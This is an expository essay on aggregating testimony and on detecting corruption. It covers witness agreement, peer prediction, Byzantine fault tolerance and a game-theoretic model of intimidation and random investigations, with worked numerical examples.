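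So an investigator may do better to find out how two witnesses came by their stories than to look for another witness. (Accusers who wait to see whether others come forward first are a harder case, which needs a theory of its own.)

### Can worthless reports add up to something?

Lewis thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility of her own. Laurence BonJour, a later philosopher, disagreed. He argued in 1985 that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, the only explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if each one's testimony is worthless alone.

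On the standard definitions, Lewis was right. A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of independent worthless reports has a combined ratio of 1. If all the witnesses to the theft guessed at random, 20 of them could name Smith and the probability of his guilt would still be 1%, because their agreement would be just as unlikely if he were guilty as if he were innocent.

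Many people find this hard to accept, and Roche explains why in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*. Suppose we have as much reason to think each witness a liar as a truth-teller. It seems clear that we should believe such witnesses if enough of them agree, but each one's report already has some value, even though it sounds worthless. With 100 suspects, a liar has 99 innocent people to choose from and will seldom name any particular one. If a witness who is equally likely to always lie or always tell the truth names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 1% to 50%, and a second such report raises it to 99%. A witness's report would be worthless only if she were 99 times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

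Bovens and Hartmann point out that someone who always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is as informative as someone who always gives the right one, provided the receiver knows which of the two she is dealing with.

### Stories that fit together

Witnesses can also support each other by reporting different facts. Bovens and Hartmann give a formula for the probability that everything the witnesses reported is true:

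probability = a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + … + anxⁿ)

Here a0 is the prior probability that all n reported facts are true, a1 is the prior probability that exactly one is false, and so on. The formula applies when every witness's report has the same likelihood ratio, and x is 1 divided by that ratio.

Suppose the jacket and the knife each have a prior probability of 10%, and x is 0.2. If the two facts are independent, the probability that both reports are true is 13%. If each fact is true 80% of the time when the other is, the probability is 65%. In that case, the knife report also supports the jacket report. The jacket report alone would have a 36% probability of being true, and the knife report raises this to 68%.

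The receiver can't always identify the more probable of two stories by scoring how well each set of reports fits together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Bovens and Hartmann and, separately, Olsson proved that any score based only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report will sometimes rank the less probable story higher, even when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable and everything else is equal. In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, which story is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that most of the scores philosophers have proposed still get the order right in most cases, so fit is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the receiver still has to consider how reliable the witnesses are.

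### Too much agreement

Witnesses make mistakes, so a long series of identical reports should eventually arouse suspicion. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues asked whether more support for a claim can lower our confidence in it. According to Yirka's (2016) report on the news site Phys.org, they found unanimous agreement so improbable that it probably indicates an error.

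Unanimous testimony can become weaker evidence as the number of witnesses grows. Suppose each witness at an identity parade picks out the suspect 80% of the time if he is guilty and 10% of the time if he is innocent, and that he is as likely to be guilty as not. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the police have spoiled the parade, perhaps by dressing him differently from the others, so that every witness will pick him whether or not he is guilty. If three witnesses all pick him, the probability that he is guilty is 98%. If ten do, it is 92%, and if twenty do, it is 68%. Twenty witnesses who each miss a guilty suspect one time in five would almost never all pick him, so a spoiled parade is the more likely explanation of their agreement. Even one witness who did not pick him would have ruled that explanation out.

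### Paying reporters for predicting each other

So far the witnesses have said what they believed. A receiver can also give them a reason to be honest by paying each one according to what the others say. Paying them just for agreeing does not work. A customer who has had a bad experience with a popular seller still expects the next customer to have a good one, so she would earn more by not complaining.

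*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this problem with a method called peer prediction. The receiver treats each customer's report as a forecast of what another customer will say, and pays her for the forecast's accuracy. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected payment when she states the probabilities she believes. One such rule pays her according to the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

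In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Of those who buy a good one, 85% have a good experience, and of those who buy a poor one, 45% do. A customer with a good experience should therefore think it 71% likely that another customer's was good too, and a customer with a bad experience should think it 54% likely. The customers need not calculate any of this, since the receiver does it for them. Suppose she pays $20 plus $10 times the logarithm, which is always negative. The payments are then:

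| Customer's report | If the other customer reports "good" | If the other customer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $16.60 | $7.57 |
| "Bad" | $13.76 | $12.33 |

A customer who has a bad experience and expects the other customer to be honest will earn $13.09 on average by saying "bad" and $12.40 by saying "good". If her experience is good, she will earn $13.99 by saying "good" and $13.35 by saying "bad". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though the receiver never finds out whether the product is good.

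However, to set the payments in the basic version, she must know how common good products are and how often each kind pleases its buyers, and the customers must share these beliefs.

There are also equilibria other than honesty. If everyone else says "good" whatever happened, a customer earns $16.60 by doing the same and $13.76 by saying "bad". The receiver then learns nothing, yet customers earn more than the $13.68 they average by being honest. They could settle on this equilibrium without talking to each other, since "always say good" is an easy rule to guess. "Always say bad" is an equilibrium too, although it pays only $12.33.

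Miller and colleagues note in passing that a receiver who can verify something herself could pay raters for predicting what she finds. This would protect her against collusion, because customers would no longer earn anything by agreeing with each other. Adding a few inspections to the original scheme would not be enough. With the payments above, if everyone else always says "good", a customer with a bad experience gains by admitting it only if the receiver compares that customer's report with an honest inspector's at least 80% of the time. The receiver would spend less by paying only for reports on products the inspector has examined, and paying more for each.

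### Answers that are more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), found a way to set the payments without knowing the probabilities in advance. He asks each respondent for two things, her own answer and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. Her score is the sum of two parts:

information score = ln(share who gave her answer / average predicted share for that answer)

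prediction score = α × the sum, over all answers, of [actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)]

The average is a geometric mean, and α is a positive number that the receiver chooses. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so it gives respondents a reason to predict honestly. The information score rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted.

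This favours honest answers because people reasonably treat their own experience as a sample of everyone's. Someone with a bad experience thinks bad experiences are more common than others believe, so she expects the share of "bad" answers to exceed the average prediction. In the product example, if the product is poor and a large number of customers answer honestly, 55% say "bad" while the average prediction is 37%, which gives "bad" an information score of +0.38 and "good" a score of −0.30. If the product is good, "bad" scores −0.73 and "good" scores +0.22. A customer with a bad experience thinks it 79% likely that the product is poor, so she expects to score +0.15 if she tells the truth and −0.19 if she lies.

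Uninformative equilibria remain. If everyone answers by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, every answer scores zero and nobody can gain by changing. Respondents have less reason to prefer this than under peer prediction, because honest answers score above zero on average when α is less than 1. But respondents would score just as well as honest ones if they all agreed to say the opposite of the truth, since the scores depend only on how often people give and predict each answer, not on what the answers mean.

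A small group can also manipulate the results. Suppose a tenth of the respondents agree to call a good product bad, and to predict that only 1% of people will do so. Their predictions lower the geometric mean and their answers raise the actual share, so the score for "bad" rises from −0.73 to +0.07. The group loses points for its inaccurate predictions, but not many if α is small.

Both methods assume people care only about the payment, which is their most serious limitation for accusations. In the peer-prediction example, a customer with a bad experience gains 69 cents by being honest, so she will say "good" if the seller offers her a dollar to do so. An employee who would lose $1,000 by complaining would need payments about 1,450 times as large, and her earnings could then vary by about $13,000 depending on what a colleague said. Larger payments would also make collusion more attractive,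 since each customer would gain about $4,200 by joining an agreement always to say "good". These schemes therefore suit people with little at stake, such as film reviewers, much better than people who may lose their jobs.

### How many liars can a group tolerate?

Computer scientists have studied a harsher problem, in which some reporters will say whatever does the most damage and may coordinate their lies. They wanted to build computer systems that keep working when some components fail and send conflicting information to the others.

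*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) poses a problem about generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but he or some of them may be traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. The paper proves that with oral messages this is possible if and only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

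The difficulty arises with as few as three generals, a commander and two lieutenants. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant tells him the commander said "retreat". Either the commander is a traitor who gave two different orders, or the other lieutenant is a traitor who is lying about what he heard. The loyal lieutenant hears the same words in both cases, so he cannot tell who the traitor is.

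A third lieutenant solves the problem if there is only one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the traitor is a lieutenant, the commander and the other loyal lieutenant outvote him. If the traitor is the commander, the lieutenants are all loyal and pass on his orders accurately, so they all have the same three versions and make the same choice.

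The one-third limit depends on how the generals communicate. Lamport and colleagues assume that messages arrive unaltered, that each general knows who sent a message, and that he notices if one is missing. A traitor can still lie about what someone else told him. If the generals can send signed messages that nobody can forge, traitors can no longer do this and the limit disappears.

A regulator is usually better placed than the generals because everyone can report to her directly, so nobody can give different versions to different people without her noticing. If the honest reporters all know the answer to a yes-or-no question, she can follow the majority as long as fewer than half of the reporters lie. The one-third limit matters when information reaches her through intermediaries, or when several agencies have to agree on what they heard. The limit also concerns only whether the loyal generals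 act together, which they could do while carrying out a foolish order.

### Finding corrupt members from what they say about each other

Suppose a regulator asks the members of an organisation which of their colleagues are corrupt. In *Corruption Detection on Networks*, Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015) study a model in which each member reports on certain others. Truthful members always report correctly, and corrupt members say whatever makes detection hardest.

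If two people vouch for each other, they are either both truthful or both corrupt, because a truthful person would have exposed a corrupt partner. If either accuses the other, at least one of them is corrupt. The regulator can therefore ignore every pair with an accusation and link the people who vouch for each other. Each linked group is then either entirely truthful or entirely corrupt. If she knows that most members of the organisation are truthful, any group containing more than half of them must be truthful, and she can believe what that group says about everybody else.

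In a team of ten with six truthful members who all report on one another, the six vouch for each other and accuse the other four. The four can also vouch for each other and accuse the six, but their group is too small to be the honest majority. With five on each side, the regulator could not tell which group was truthful.

Earlier research looked for ways to identify every corrupt member, which takes many reports. If up to 400 people in an organisation of 1,000 may be corrupt, at least 400 colleagues must report on each member. Alon and colleagues showed that a fixed number of reports per person can be enough to identify almost everyone, however large the organisation, provided that most members are truthful.

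However, Alon and colleagues proved that the network of reports needs a property called expansion, which means roughly that no large group has only a few links to everyone else. For example, in an organisation with 20 departments of 50 people, the department heads might be the only ones who report on anyone outside their own department. If all 20 heads are corrupt, they can cut the departments off from each other, even though they make up just 2% of the organisation. The regulator would then see 20 groups whose members vouch for one another, and could not tell a thoroughly corrupt department from an honest one. She would do better to ask people at every level about colleagues in other departments.

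Corrupt officials can denounce one another, which can make it harder for a regulator to work out who is truthful. Some earlier work assumed that the corrupt protect each other. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018), a follow-up study about how to find even one truthful member, drops this assumption, and the best strategies it describes for the corrupt rely on their ability to denounce one another. An official who exposes a corrupt colleague therefore hasn't shown that he is honest himself.

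The model requires truthful members to know for certain whether the colleagues they report on are corrupt and to be willing to say so. An honest clerk who vouches for a corrupt boss out of fear counts as corrupt in the model. The regulator therefore needs a majority who are honest, well informed and unafraid, and an organisation in serious trouble may not have one.

### A few facts the receiver can trust

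When most reporters are dishonest, comparing their reports cannot show which of them to believe. Suppose a regulator asks 900 employees how many hours a week they work, and 300 say about 40, 300 say about 50 and 300 say about 60. If she knows only that a third of the employees are honest, she has no reason to believe one group over another.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines two ways to make progress with data like these. In list-decodable learning, the receiver accepts a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Here the list would be 40, 50 and 60. The dishonest majority cannot make it very long, because each false answer needs as many supporters as the true one. In semi-verified learning, the receiver also has a few data points that she knows are genuine, such as time sheets she has checked herself. These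 would show which of the three answers is right.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply a similar idea to a manager who asks many workers to rate many items. Only some of the workers are reliable, and the rest may conspire. The manager can rate a few items herself, and she wants to collect almost all the good items while letting in only a small share of bad ones. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that she can do this, and that the number of ratings she must make does not grow with the number of items.

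A simple case shows why so few checks can be enough. Suppose a fifth of the workers are honest and agree on everything, while the others form four equally large groups, each with its own false set of ratings. The manager then has five versions to choose from. If each false version is wrong about at least a fifth of the items, checking 30 items picked at random will expose all four with a probability above 99%, whether there are a thousand items or a million. She must keep secret which items she will check until the ratings are in, or the liars will tell the truth about those 30 and lie about the rest. A group that lies about only a handful of items will probably go undetected, and those may be the items that matter most.

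The general result is less practical than this example suggests. If α is the share of reliable workers, β the share of good items and ε the share of bad items that the manager will tolerate, the number of ratings she must make is proportional to 1/(βε²) and the number each worker must make is proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), apart from some slowly growing factors. With a fifth of the workers reliable, half the items good and a tolerance of 10%, the formulas give about 200 ratings for the manager but 2.5 million for each worker. These figures leave out unknown constants, and fewer ratings than the proof requires might be enough in practice. Still, the guarantee is probably of little use to a regulator with a few hundred reports.

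According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), previous methods could only produce lists in which even the best answer was rather inaccurate, so a receiver who used trusted data to choose from such a list still got an inaccurate answer. The best way to combine a little trusted data with a lot of untrusted data was still an open question.

All these methods also need some honest reports. If the accused has frightened every employee into saying "40 hours", the list has only one entry. The regulator's few time sheets may show that this entry is wrong, but she must then work out the true figure from the time sheets alone.

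## What happens when the accused can punish the reporter?

Comparing reports works only if some people are willing to speak, and the accused may be able to stop them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel worked out how a receiver should act on accusations when the accused can punish the reporter.

The usual remedy is anonymity. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to set up anonymous reporting channels. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a later draft of the same paper, point out that anonymity does little good when only a few people know what happened. If a police officer takes a bribe on patrol, only his partner can have seen it. They also cite experiments by Kaplan and colleagues in which anonymous channels did not make people more inclined to report.

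### Players, moves and payoffs

Suppose an official may take bribes, his clerk sees whether he does, and an anti-corruption agency decides whether to investigate him. The agency first commits publicly to investigating with probability σ1 if the clerk accuses the official and with probability σ0, the baseline intervention rate, if she does not. The official then chooses whether to be corrupt and threatens the clerk, who decides whether to accuse him. If the agency investigates, he carries out the threat.

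The official sees only whether the agency investigates him, not the clerk's message. He and the agency can both commit in advance to how they will act, while the clerk does what is best for her when her turn comes.

Corruption benefits the official and harms the agency. An investigation hurts the official if he is corrupt but, in the basic version, does not hurt him if he is honest. Punishing the clerk also hurts the official, and harsher punishments hurt him more. The agency would rather investigate an honest official than tolerate a corrupt one, but would prefer to do neither. The clerk dislikes seeing an honest official investigated, so she has no reason to accuse him falsely.

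The agency cannot stop the official from punishing the reporter, an assumption that is often realistic even where the law forbids retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a study by Miceli and colleagues in which the reported rate of retaliation against US federal employees rose between 1980 and 1992, although Congress had strengthened whistleblower protections.

### Why the threat can be free

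If the agency investigates only when the clerk accuses the official, σ0 is zero and an investigation proves that she accused him. He can keep her quiet by threatening a punishment that outweighs anything she could gain from speaking. The agency then never investigates, so he never has to carry out the threat, and it doesn't matter how much punishing her would hurt him.

More witnesses would not solve the problem, since the accused can threaten all of them in the same way. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove this on the assumption that, when more than one equilibrium is possible, the witnesses settle on the one that suits the accused. They also show that, in the basic model, the agency gains nothing by letting the clerk report the threat as well as the corruption.

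The official is worse off if the agency sometimes investigates without an accusation. The clerk can then plausibly deny that she caused an investigation. The official cannot tell whether she is lying, so his threat works only if it covers every investigation, including those she did not cause. He will therefore sometimes have to punish a clerk who kept quiet, which also hurts him. The threat also deters her less, because she may be punished even if she keeps quiet.

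### How much punishment buys silence

Let v1 be the clerk's gain when the agency investigates a corrupt official she has accused, v0 her gain when it investigates him although she kept quiet, and r the punishment. If she accuses him, she expects σ1(v1 − r). If she keeps quiet, she expects σ0(v0 − r). Silence is better for her once r is greater than

r(λ) = (λv1 − v0) / (λ − 1) = v1 + (v1 − v0) / (λ − 1)

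where λ = σ1/σ0 is the intervention ratio. If this number is negative, she keeps quiet without any threat, as villagers might if they expect donors to withdraw aid after a scandal.

The intervention ratio is the kind of likelihood ratio the agency would use to weigh an accusation, but here the official draws the inference. It measures how strongly an investigation suggests that the clerk accused him. If λ is 1, the official learns nothing from an investigation, and no threat can silence a clerk who prefers telling the truth. As λ grows, the punishment needed to silence the clerk falls towards v1.

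The official must also decide whether silencing her is worth the cost. Let L be his loss when the agency investigates him and he is corrupt, and k(r) the cost to him of inflicting the punishment r. If he lets her speak, he expects to lose σ1L. If he silences her, he expects to lose σ0(L + k(r)). He therefore silences her when

λ > 1 + k(r(λ)) / L

The left side rises with λ, while the right side falls or stays the same, so there is a single threshold, λ0. A corrupt official silences his clerk if λ is above λ0, but lets her accuse him and accepts the risk if λ is below it.

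### A worked example

The 2014 working paper illustrates the model with numbers. The official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if the agency investigates him while he is corrupt. He loses 20 for each unit of punishment he inflicts on the clerk. The clerk gains 4 when the agency investigates a corrupt official she has accused and 1 when it investigates a corrupt official she has not accused. She loses 2 when it investigates an honest official.

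The punishment needed for silence is therefore 4 + 3/(λ − 1), and the threshold is where

λ − 1 = 2 × [4 + 3/(λ − 1)]

Multiplying both sides by λ − 1 gives (λ − 1)² − 8(λ − 1) − 6 = 0, so λ0 = 5 + √22, or about 9.7. If the agency is more than 9.7 times as likely to investigate after an accusation as after silence, a corrupt official will silence his clerk.

To keep the official honest, the agency has to make corruption unprofitable whether or not he silences the reporter. He would gain 5 from corruption. If she accuses him, his expected loss of 10σ1 must be at least that much, so σ1 must be at least 50%. If he silences her by threatening a punishment of r, his expected loss of σ0 × (10 + 20r) must also be at least 5. The agency wants σ0 to be as low as possible because it will investigate honest officials at that rate. Its best policy is to set σ1 at 50% and σ0 at 50% divided by 9.7, or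 about 5.2%. The official would then need to threaten a punishment of 4.35, and he would lose 87 by inflicting it. He would also lose 10 from the investigation, for a total of 97, and 5.2% of that is about 5, which cancels his gain from corruption.

The table compares this policy with some others. An honest official's payoff is always zero, and the model assumes that he stays honest if corruption would gain him nothing.

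| Accused officials investigated (σ1) | Unaccused officials investigated (σ0) | λ | Punishment needed for silence | Payoff if corrupt and accused | Payoff if corrupt and clerk silenced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | infinite | 4.00 | −5.0 | +5.0 | Corrupt, unreported |
| 100% | 5% | 20 | 4.16 | −5.0 | +0.3 | Corrupt, unreported |
| 40% | 5% | 8 | 4.43 | +1.0 | +0.1 | Corrupt, reported |
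| 50% | 5.2% | 9.6 | 4.35 | 0.0 | −0.04 | Honest |
| 100% | 5.4% | 18.5 | 4.17 | −5.0 | −0.04 | Honest |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | no punishment is enough | 0.0 | not possible | Honest |

The second and third policies differ only in the share of accusations the agency investigates. The official is corrupt under both, but the agency hears about it only when it investigates 40% of accusations instead of all of them.

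In the last row, the agency ignores the clerks and investigates half of all officials at random. This also keeps everyone honest, but in a country with 1,000 officials it requires 500 investigations, compared with about 52 under the best policy. Nobody is corrupt under the best policy, so no clerk ever accuses anyone. The agency can investigate so few officials only because the clerks would report corruption if it occurred.

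These rates depend heavily on how much the official loses by punishing someone. If he lost 2 instead of 20 for each unit of punishment, the threshold would fall to about 2.3, and the agency would have to investigate 22% of unaccused officials. If he lost 40, investigating 2.8% would be enough. An agency seldom knows these numbers, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that it look for a workable ratio by changing its policy and watching how complaints change.

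### The British accounting regulator

Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which investigated the accounts of publicly owned companies, made a change of this kind. Until 2004 it opened investigations only after credible complaints, so its baseline rate was zero. It then began to examine between 180 and 270 companies a year whether or not anyone had complained, while still following up complaints. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011.

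A possible explanation, based on the model, is that the new system made it harder for a company to tell whether its auditor had complained. The auditor is often the person best placed to spot false accounts, but depends on the company for future business. Under the old system, a company under investigation would have had reason to suspect its auditor. Under the new one, the auditor could plausibly say that the panel had chosen the company without a complaint.

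Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case "merely a suggestive anecdote". Accounting standards were changing across Europe in the same years, which could have given people more to complain about. Complaints may also have risen because the panel now looked more active. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a study of random audits that shares its title with the 2014 draft, Muço (2019) writes that audits could encourage whistleblowers by providing deniability and by making it more likely that somebody will listen.

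There is some evidence that visible enforcement can have this effect by itself. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that press releases by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, brought in more tips from employees, even though a press release does not hide who complained. These tips led to more inspections and more detected violations.

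It would help to know who sent the extra complaints to the British panel. If deniability caused the increase, most of them should have come from auditors and other insiders whom the companies could punish. An investor with no ties to a company had little to fear under either system, so a similar rise in complaints from such investors would suggest that people complained because they expected the panel to act.

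### Would either side keep its word?

The best policy requires the agency to do two things that it will later regret. It must keep investigating officials at random even when it has good reason to think they are all honest, and it must leave half of all accusations uninvestigated. If it drops the random investigations to save money, σ0 falls to zero and the official can again silence his clerk with a threat he never has to carry out.

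A reputation for keeping to the policy could help, but when an agency does not investigate an accusation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it followed its rule or protected a friend. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into the way complaints are recorded, so that officials have no discretion later. They also suggest that a government could investigate every accusation, so that nobody can suspect it of shielding the corrupt. In the worked example, the baseline rate would only have to rise from 5.2% to 5.4%. But λ would then be far above the threshold, and any officials who stood to gain more than 5 from corruption could be corrupt without the agency hearing about them.

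The official also might not carry out his threat. When the agency investigates him at random, he can be fairly sure that his clerk kept quiet, because his threat was meant to ensure it. The model still assumes that he punishes her, at a cost of 87, to keep his word. Many officials would probably not punish her, and a clerk who expected this could safely make an accusation. The model may therefore overstate how many random investigations an agency needs. But an official who enjoys revenge may not mind the cost, and the agency would need to investigate more often to deter him.

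### Bribes and leaks

Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that the official will not pay his clerk for silence if punishing the clerk does the official little enough harm and an investigation is unlikely to reveal anything to him. The worked example meets neither condition, because punishing the clerk does the official a lot of harm and he always notices an investigation.

Suppose he could pay the clerk, with each unit of benefit to her costing him one unit, and promised to do so whenever no investigation took place. A payment of 4.35 would silence her as well as a threatened punishment of 4.35. He would have to pay it about 95% of the time, at an average cost of 4.1, while the threat would cost him 4.5 on average. After also subtracting his expected loss of 0.5 from random investigations, he would still gain about 0.4 from corruption, so the policy would fail to deter him. The agency would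 have to raise the baseline investigation rate to about 8% to keep him honest.

Random investigations are a weaker defence against bribes than against threats. They discourage threats by forcing the accused to carry them out, which also harms him. But he pays a bribe only when there is no investigation, so random investigations slightly reduce how often he has to pay. Bribery may have other drawbacks for him, since the payments can leave a trail. If each unit of bribe cost him more than about 1.09 units, he would again prefer threats, and the original policy would work.

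A leak can do more damage than a bribe. Suppose that, whenever the agency investigates after an accusation, there is a 10% chance that someone leaks the accuser's name to the official. He can then threaten to punish the clerk only if he learns that she accused him. Under the agency's best policy, a threatened punishment of about 39 would silence her. With no accusation to leak, he never has to carry out the threat, and the random investigations no longer protect her.

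This depends on his being able to threaten such a severe punishment, which the model allows because it sets no limit. If the worst punishment he could threaten were 20, the leak would have to be about twice as likely. An agency might therefore protect reporters better by preventing leaks from its own staff than by adding investigations. The general version of the model allows for leaks and still reaches the main conclusion that a very high intervention ratio leads to silence. But an agency cannot safely use rates that assume perfect secrecy.

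### The cost to honest officials

Investigations usually harm even innocent people, since they can take months and damage reputations. In another of the paper's examples, an honest official loses 4.5 if investigated and a corrupt one loses 10, with everything else as before. Suppose the agency investigates 60% of accused officials and 10% of the others. An honest official expects to lose 0.45. A corrupt official whose clerk reports him gains 5 from the bribe but expects to lose 6 from the investigation, a net loss of 1, so he prefers to be honest.

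If the agency raises the baseline rate to 30%, an honest official expects to lose 1.35. A corrupt official still expects to lose only 1, because his clerk accuses him and he faces the 60% rate as before, so the official now prefers corruption. A baseline rate that is too low lets officials silence their clerks, but one that is too high reduces the reward for honesty.

Malicious reporters make matters worse. In another example, an honest official loses 2 from an investigation and a corrupt one loses 10. The clerk gains 2 when the agency investigates an honest official. When it investigates a corrupt one, she gains 3.5 if she accused him and 1 if she kept quiet. An honest official can stop her from lying about him by threatening a punishment of 2, but he would lose 40 by carrying it out. By the same reasoning as before, he benefits from making the threat only if λ is above 21. A corrupt official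 loses more from an investigation, so he silences her whenever λ is above about 8.7.

A clerk like this is useless to the agency at any ratio. If λ is below 8.7, she accuses everybody, and if it is above 21, she accuses nobody. In between, she accuses only honest officials, so an accusation from her would prove the official innocent. Most clerks are presumably not like this, but the agency cannot easily tell which ones are. If complaints increase after it begins random investigations, the new ones may include both true and false accusations that people were previously too frightened to make.

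## What do complaint numbers reveal about hidden wrongdoing?

Some governments collect complaints on a large scale. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, the Citizen Feedback Model asks people who have used public services whether they encountered corruption, and the province's technology board passes the most suspicious cases to the authorities. If such complaints fall by half, officials may have become more honest or better at frightening people out of complaining. Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who discuss the scheme, worked out how much an agency can infer from such numbers when it has no hard evidence.

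### Why a single complaint rate is not enough

Suppose an agency investigates 25% of the officials whose clerks accuse them and 5% of the others, and 30% of clerks make an accusation. The complaint rate depends on three numbers that the agency does not know:

complaint rate = C × a + (1 − C) × f

Here C is the share of officials who are corrupt, a is the share of corrupt officials whose clerks accuse them, and f is the share of honest officials whose clerks accuse them. Very different combinations of the three give the same 30%.

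| Corrupt officials per 100 | Complaints about corrupt officials | Complaints about honest officials | Total complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In the first row, all the complaints come from malicious clerks. In the last row, every official is corrupt and 70 of the 100 clerks keep quiet.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel proved that this problem is general. As long as both investigation rates lie strictly between 0 and 100%, any complaint rate under a single policy is compatible with any level of corruption from 0 to 100%. For each combination, the proof describes a population in which everyone acts in their own interest. Some clerks gain a lot from an investigation and speak up, while others gain so little that a slight threat silences them. Some honest officials have malicious clerks but would lose too much by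 punishing them.

More complaints of the same kind would not help the agency tell which row of the table describes its situation. Surveying a million clerks would only measure the 30% more precisely.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the agency knew that clerks accuse at least half of corrupt officials and at most 5% of honest ones, a complaint rate of 30% would mean that between 26% and 60% of officials were corrupt. But an agency that suspects widespread intimidation has little reason to assume that at least half of the clerks who see corruption report it.

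### Raising both investigation rates together

The agency can learn more by raising both rates in the same proportion. Suppose it doubles them, from 5% to 10% for officials nobody has accused and from 25% to 50% for those whose clerks accuse them. The intervention ratio λ, which determines how severe a threat an official needs to silence his clerk, stays at 5. If complaints fall from 30% to 12% once everyone has adjusted, the agency can conclude that corruption has fallen by at least 18 percentage points.

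When an official behaves as before and makes the same threat, his clerk compares what she expects from accusing him with what she expects from keeping quiet. Both depend on the chance of an investigation, so doubling the two rates doubles both amounts and leaves her choice the same. The official also chooses the same threat, because what he expects to lose by silencing her and what he expects to lose by letting her speak both double. So if he is as honest or corrupt as before, the agency gets the same report about him.

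His decision to be corrupt can change, because the benefit of corruption does not double. He is corrupt if

π > σ0 × D

where π is his gain from corruption and σ0 is the baseline rate. D measures how much more he loses through investigations and retaliation if he is corrupt than if he is honest. It depends on λ but not on how high the two rates are. Raising σ0 while λ stays fixed can therefore make a corrupt official honest, but it cannot make an honest one corrupt. (If D is zero or negative, he is corrupt at any rate.)

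So every changed report is about an official who has stopped being corrupt. In the example, at least 18% of officials were corrupt before the change and at least 18% are honest now. Corruption could have fallen from 18% to zero, or from 100% to 82%.

Wrongdoing may fall by more than complaints do, because some officials who reformed had always silenced their clerks, and new complaints can offset lost ones. For example, if 25 of every 100 officials reform, 20 complaints may disappear while 2 new ones arrive, so complaints fall by only 18.

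A rise in complaints also implies a fall in corruption, which is harder to believe. Complaints can rise as corruption falls because a corrupt official has more to fear from an investigation than an honest one, so he has more reason to silence a malicious clerk. If he reforms, he may stop threatening her, and she then accuses him falsely.

The malicious clerk from the previous section's example behaves this way when λ is 10. Suppose the agency investigates 5% of unaccused officials and 50% of accused ones. Her official gains 5 from corruption and expects to lose about 4.3 from random investigations and from punishing her, so corruption leaves him 0.7 better off. If he were honest, she would accuse him and he would expect to lose 1. He therefore chooses corruption, and she keeps quiet. If the rates double to 10% and 100%, corruption leaves him 3.6 worse off, while he would lose only 2 by being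 honest. He becomes honest and she accuses him. In a country full of such pairs, complaints would rise from zero to 100% as corruption fell from 100% to zero. Every complaint would be false, but the agency could still infer from the rise that corruption had fallen.

### What could go wrong with the comparison

If the agency compares complaints from two years, something other than its policy may explain the change. It would do better to assign officials at random to the old or new rates and tell them which rates apply to them. With 1,000 officials in each group, chance could move the measured difference of 18 points by about 3.5 points either way.

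The result holds even if the agency does not know how much officials gain from corruption, how many clerks are malicious or how often names leak. But the agency must assume that nobody benefits from being investigated, and that clerks would rather tell the truth if their report did not affect the chance of an investigation.

However, the model also assumes that complaining takes no effort. Suppose that writing a complaint takes a clerk effort worth 1, and that she gains 4 from an investigation of a corrupt official if she has accused him and 1 if she has not. Nobody threatens her. If the chance of an investigation is 5% without a complaint and 25% with one, accusing him raises her expected gain by 0.95, which is less than the effort, so she stays silent. If the chances double to 10% and 50%, accusing him raises it by 1.90, so she complains. Complaints rise even though the official is as corrupt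 as before. This concern is realistic, since Heese and Leonelli found that publicity about enforcement brings in more tips. When investigation rates go up, a fall in complaints is therefore safer evidence than a rise, because the higher rates make complaining more worth the effort.

### A misleading fall in complaints

If λ also changes, clerks may change their reports even if officials don't change their behavior. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give an example in which complaints fall from 70% to 30% while corruption rises from zero to 30%.

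The example has two kinds of official. Seventy percent have malicious clerks and lose nothing from an investigation if they are honest. The other 30% have truthful clerks but lose 4.5 from an investigation even if they are honest. In both groups, an official gains 5 from being corrupt and loses 10 if he is corrupt and investigated. The result follows if, for instance, the agency at first investigates 10% of unaccused officials and 56% of accused ones, then switches to investigating 60% of all officials whatever their clerks say. The switch lowers λ from 5.6 to 1.

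| | Old policy (10%, 56%) | New policy (60%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 officials with malicious clerks | Honest, 70 false complaints | Honest, no complaints |
| 30 officials with truthful clerks | Honest, no complaints | Corrupt, 30 true complaints |
| Total complaints | 70 | 30 |
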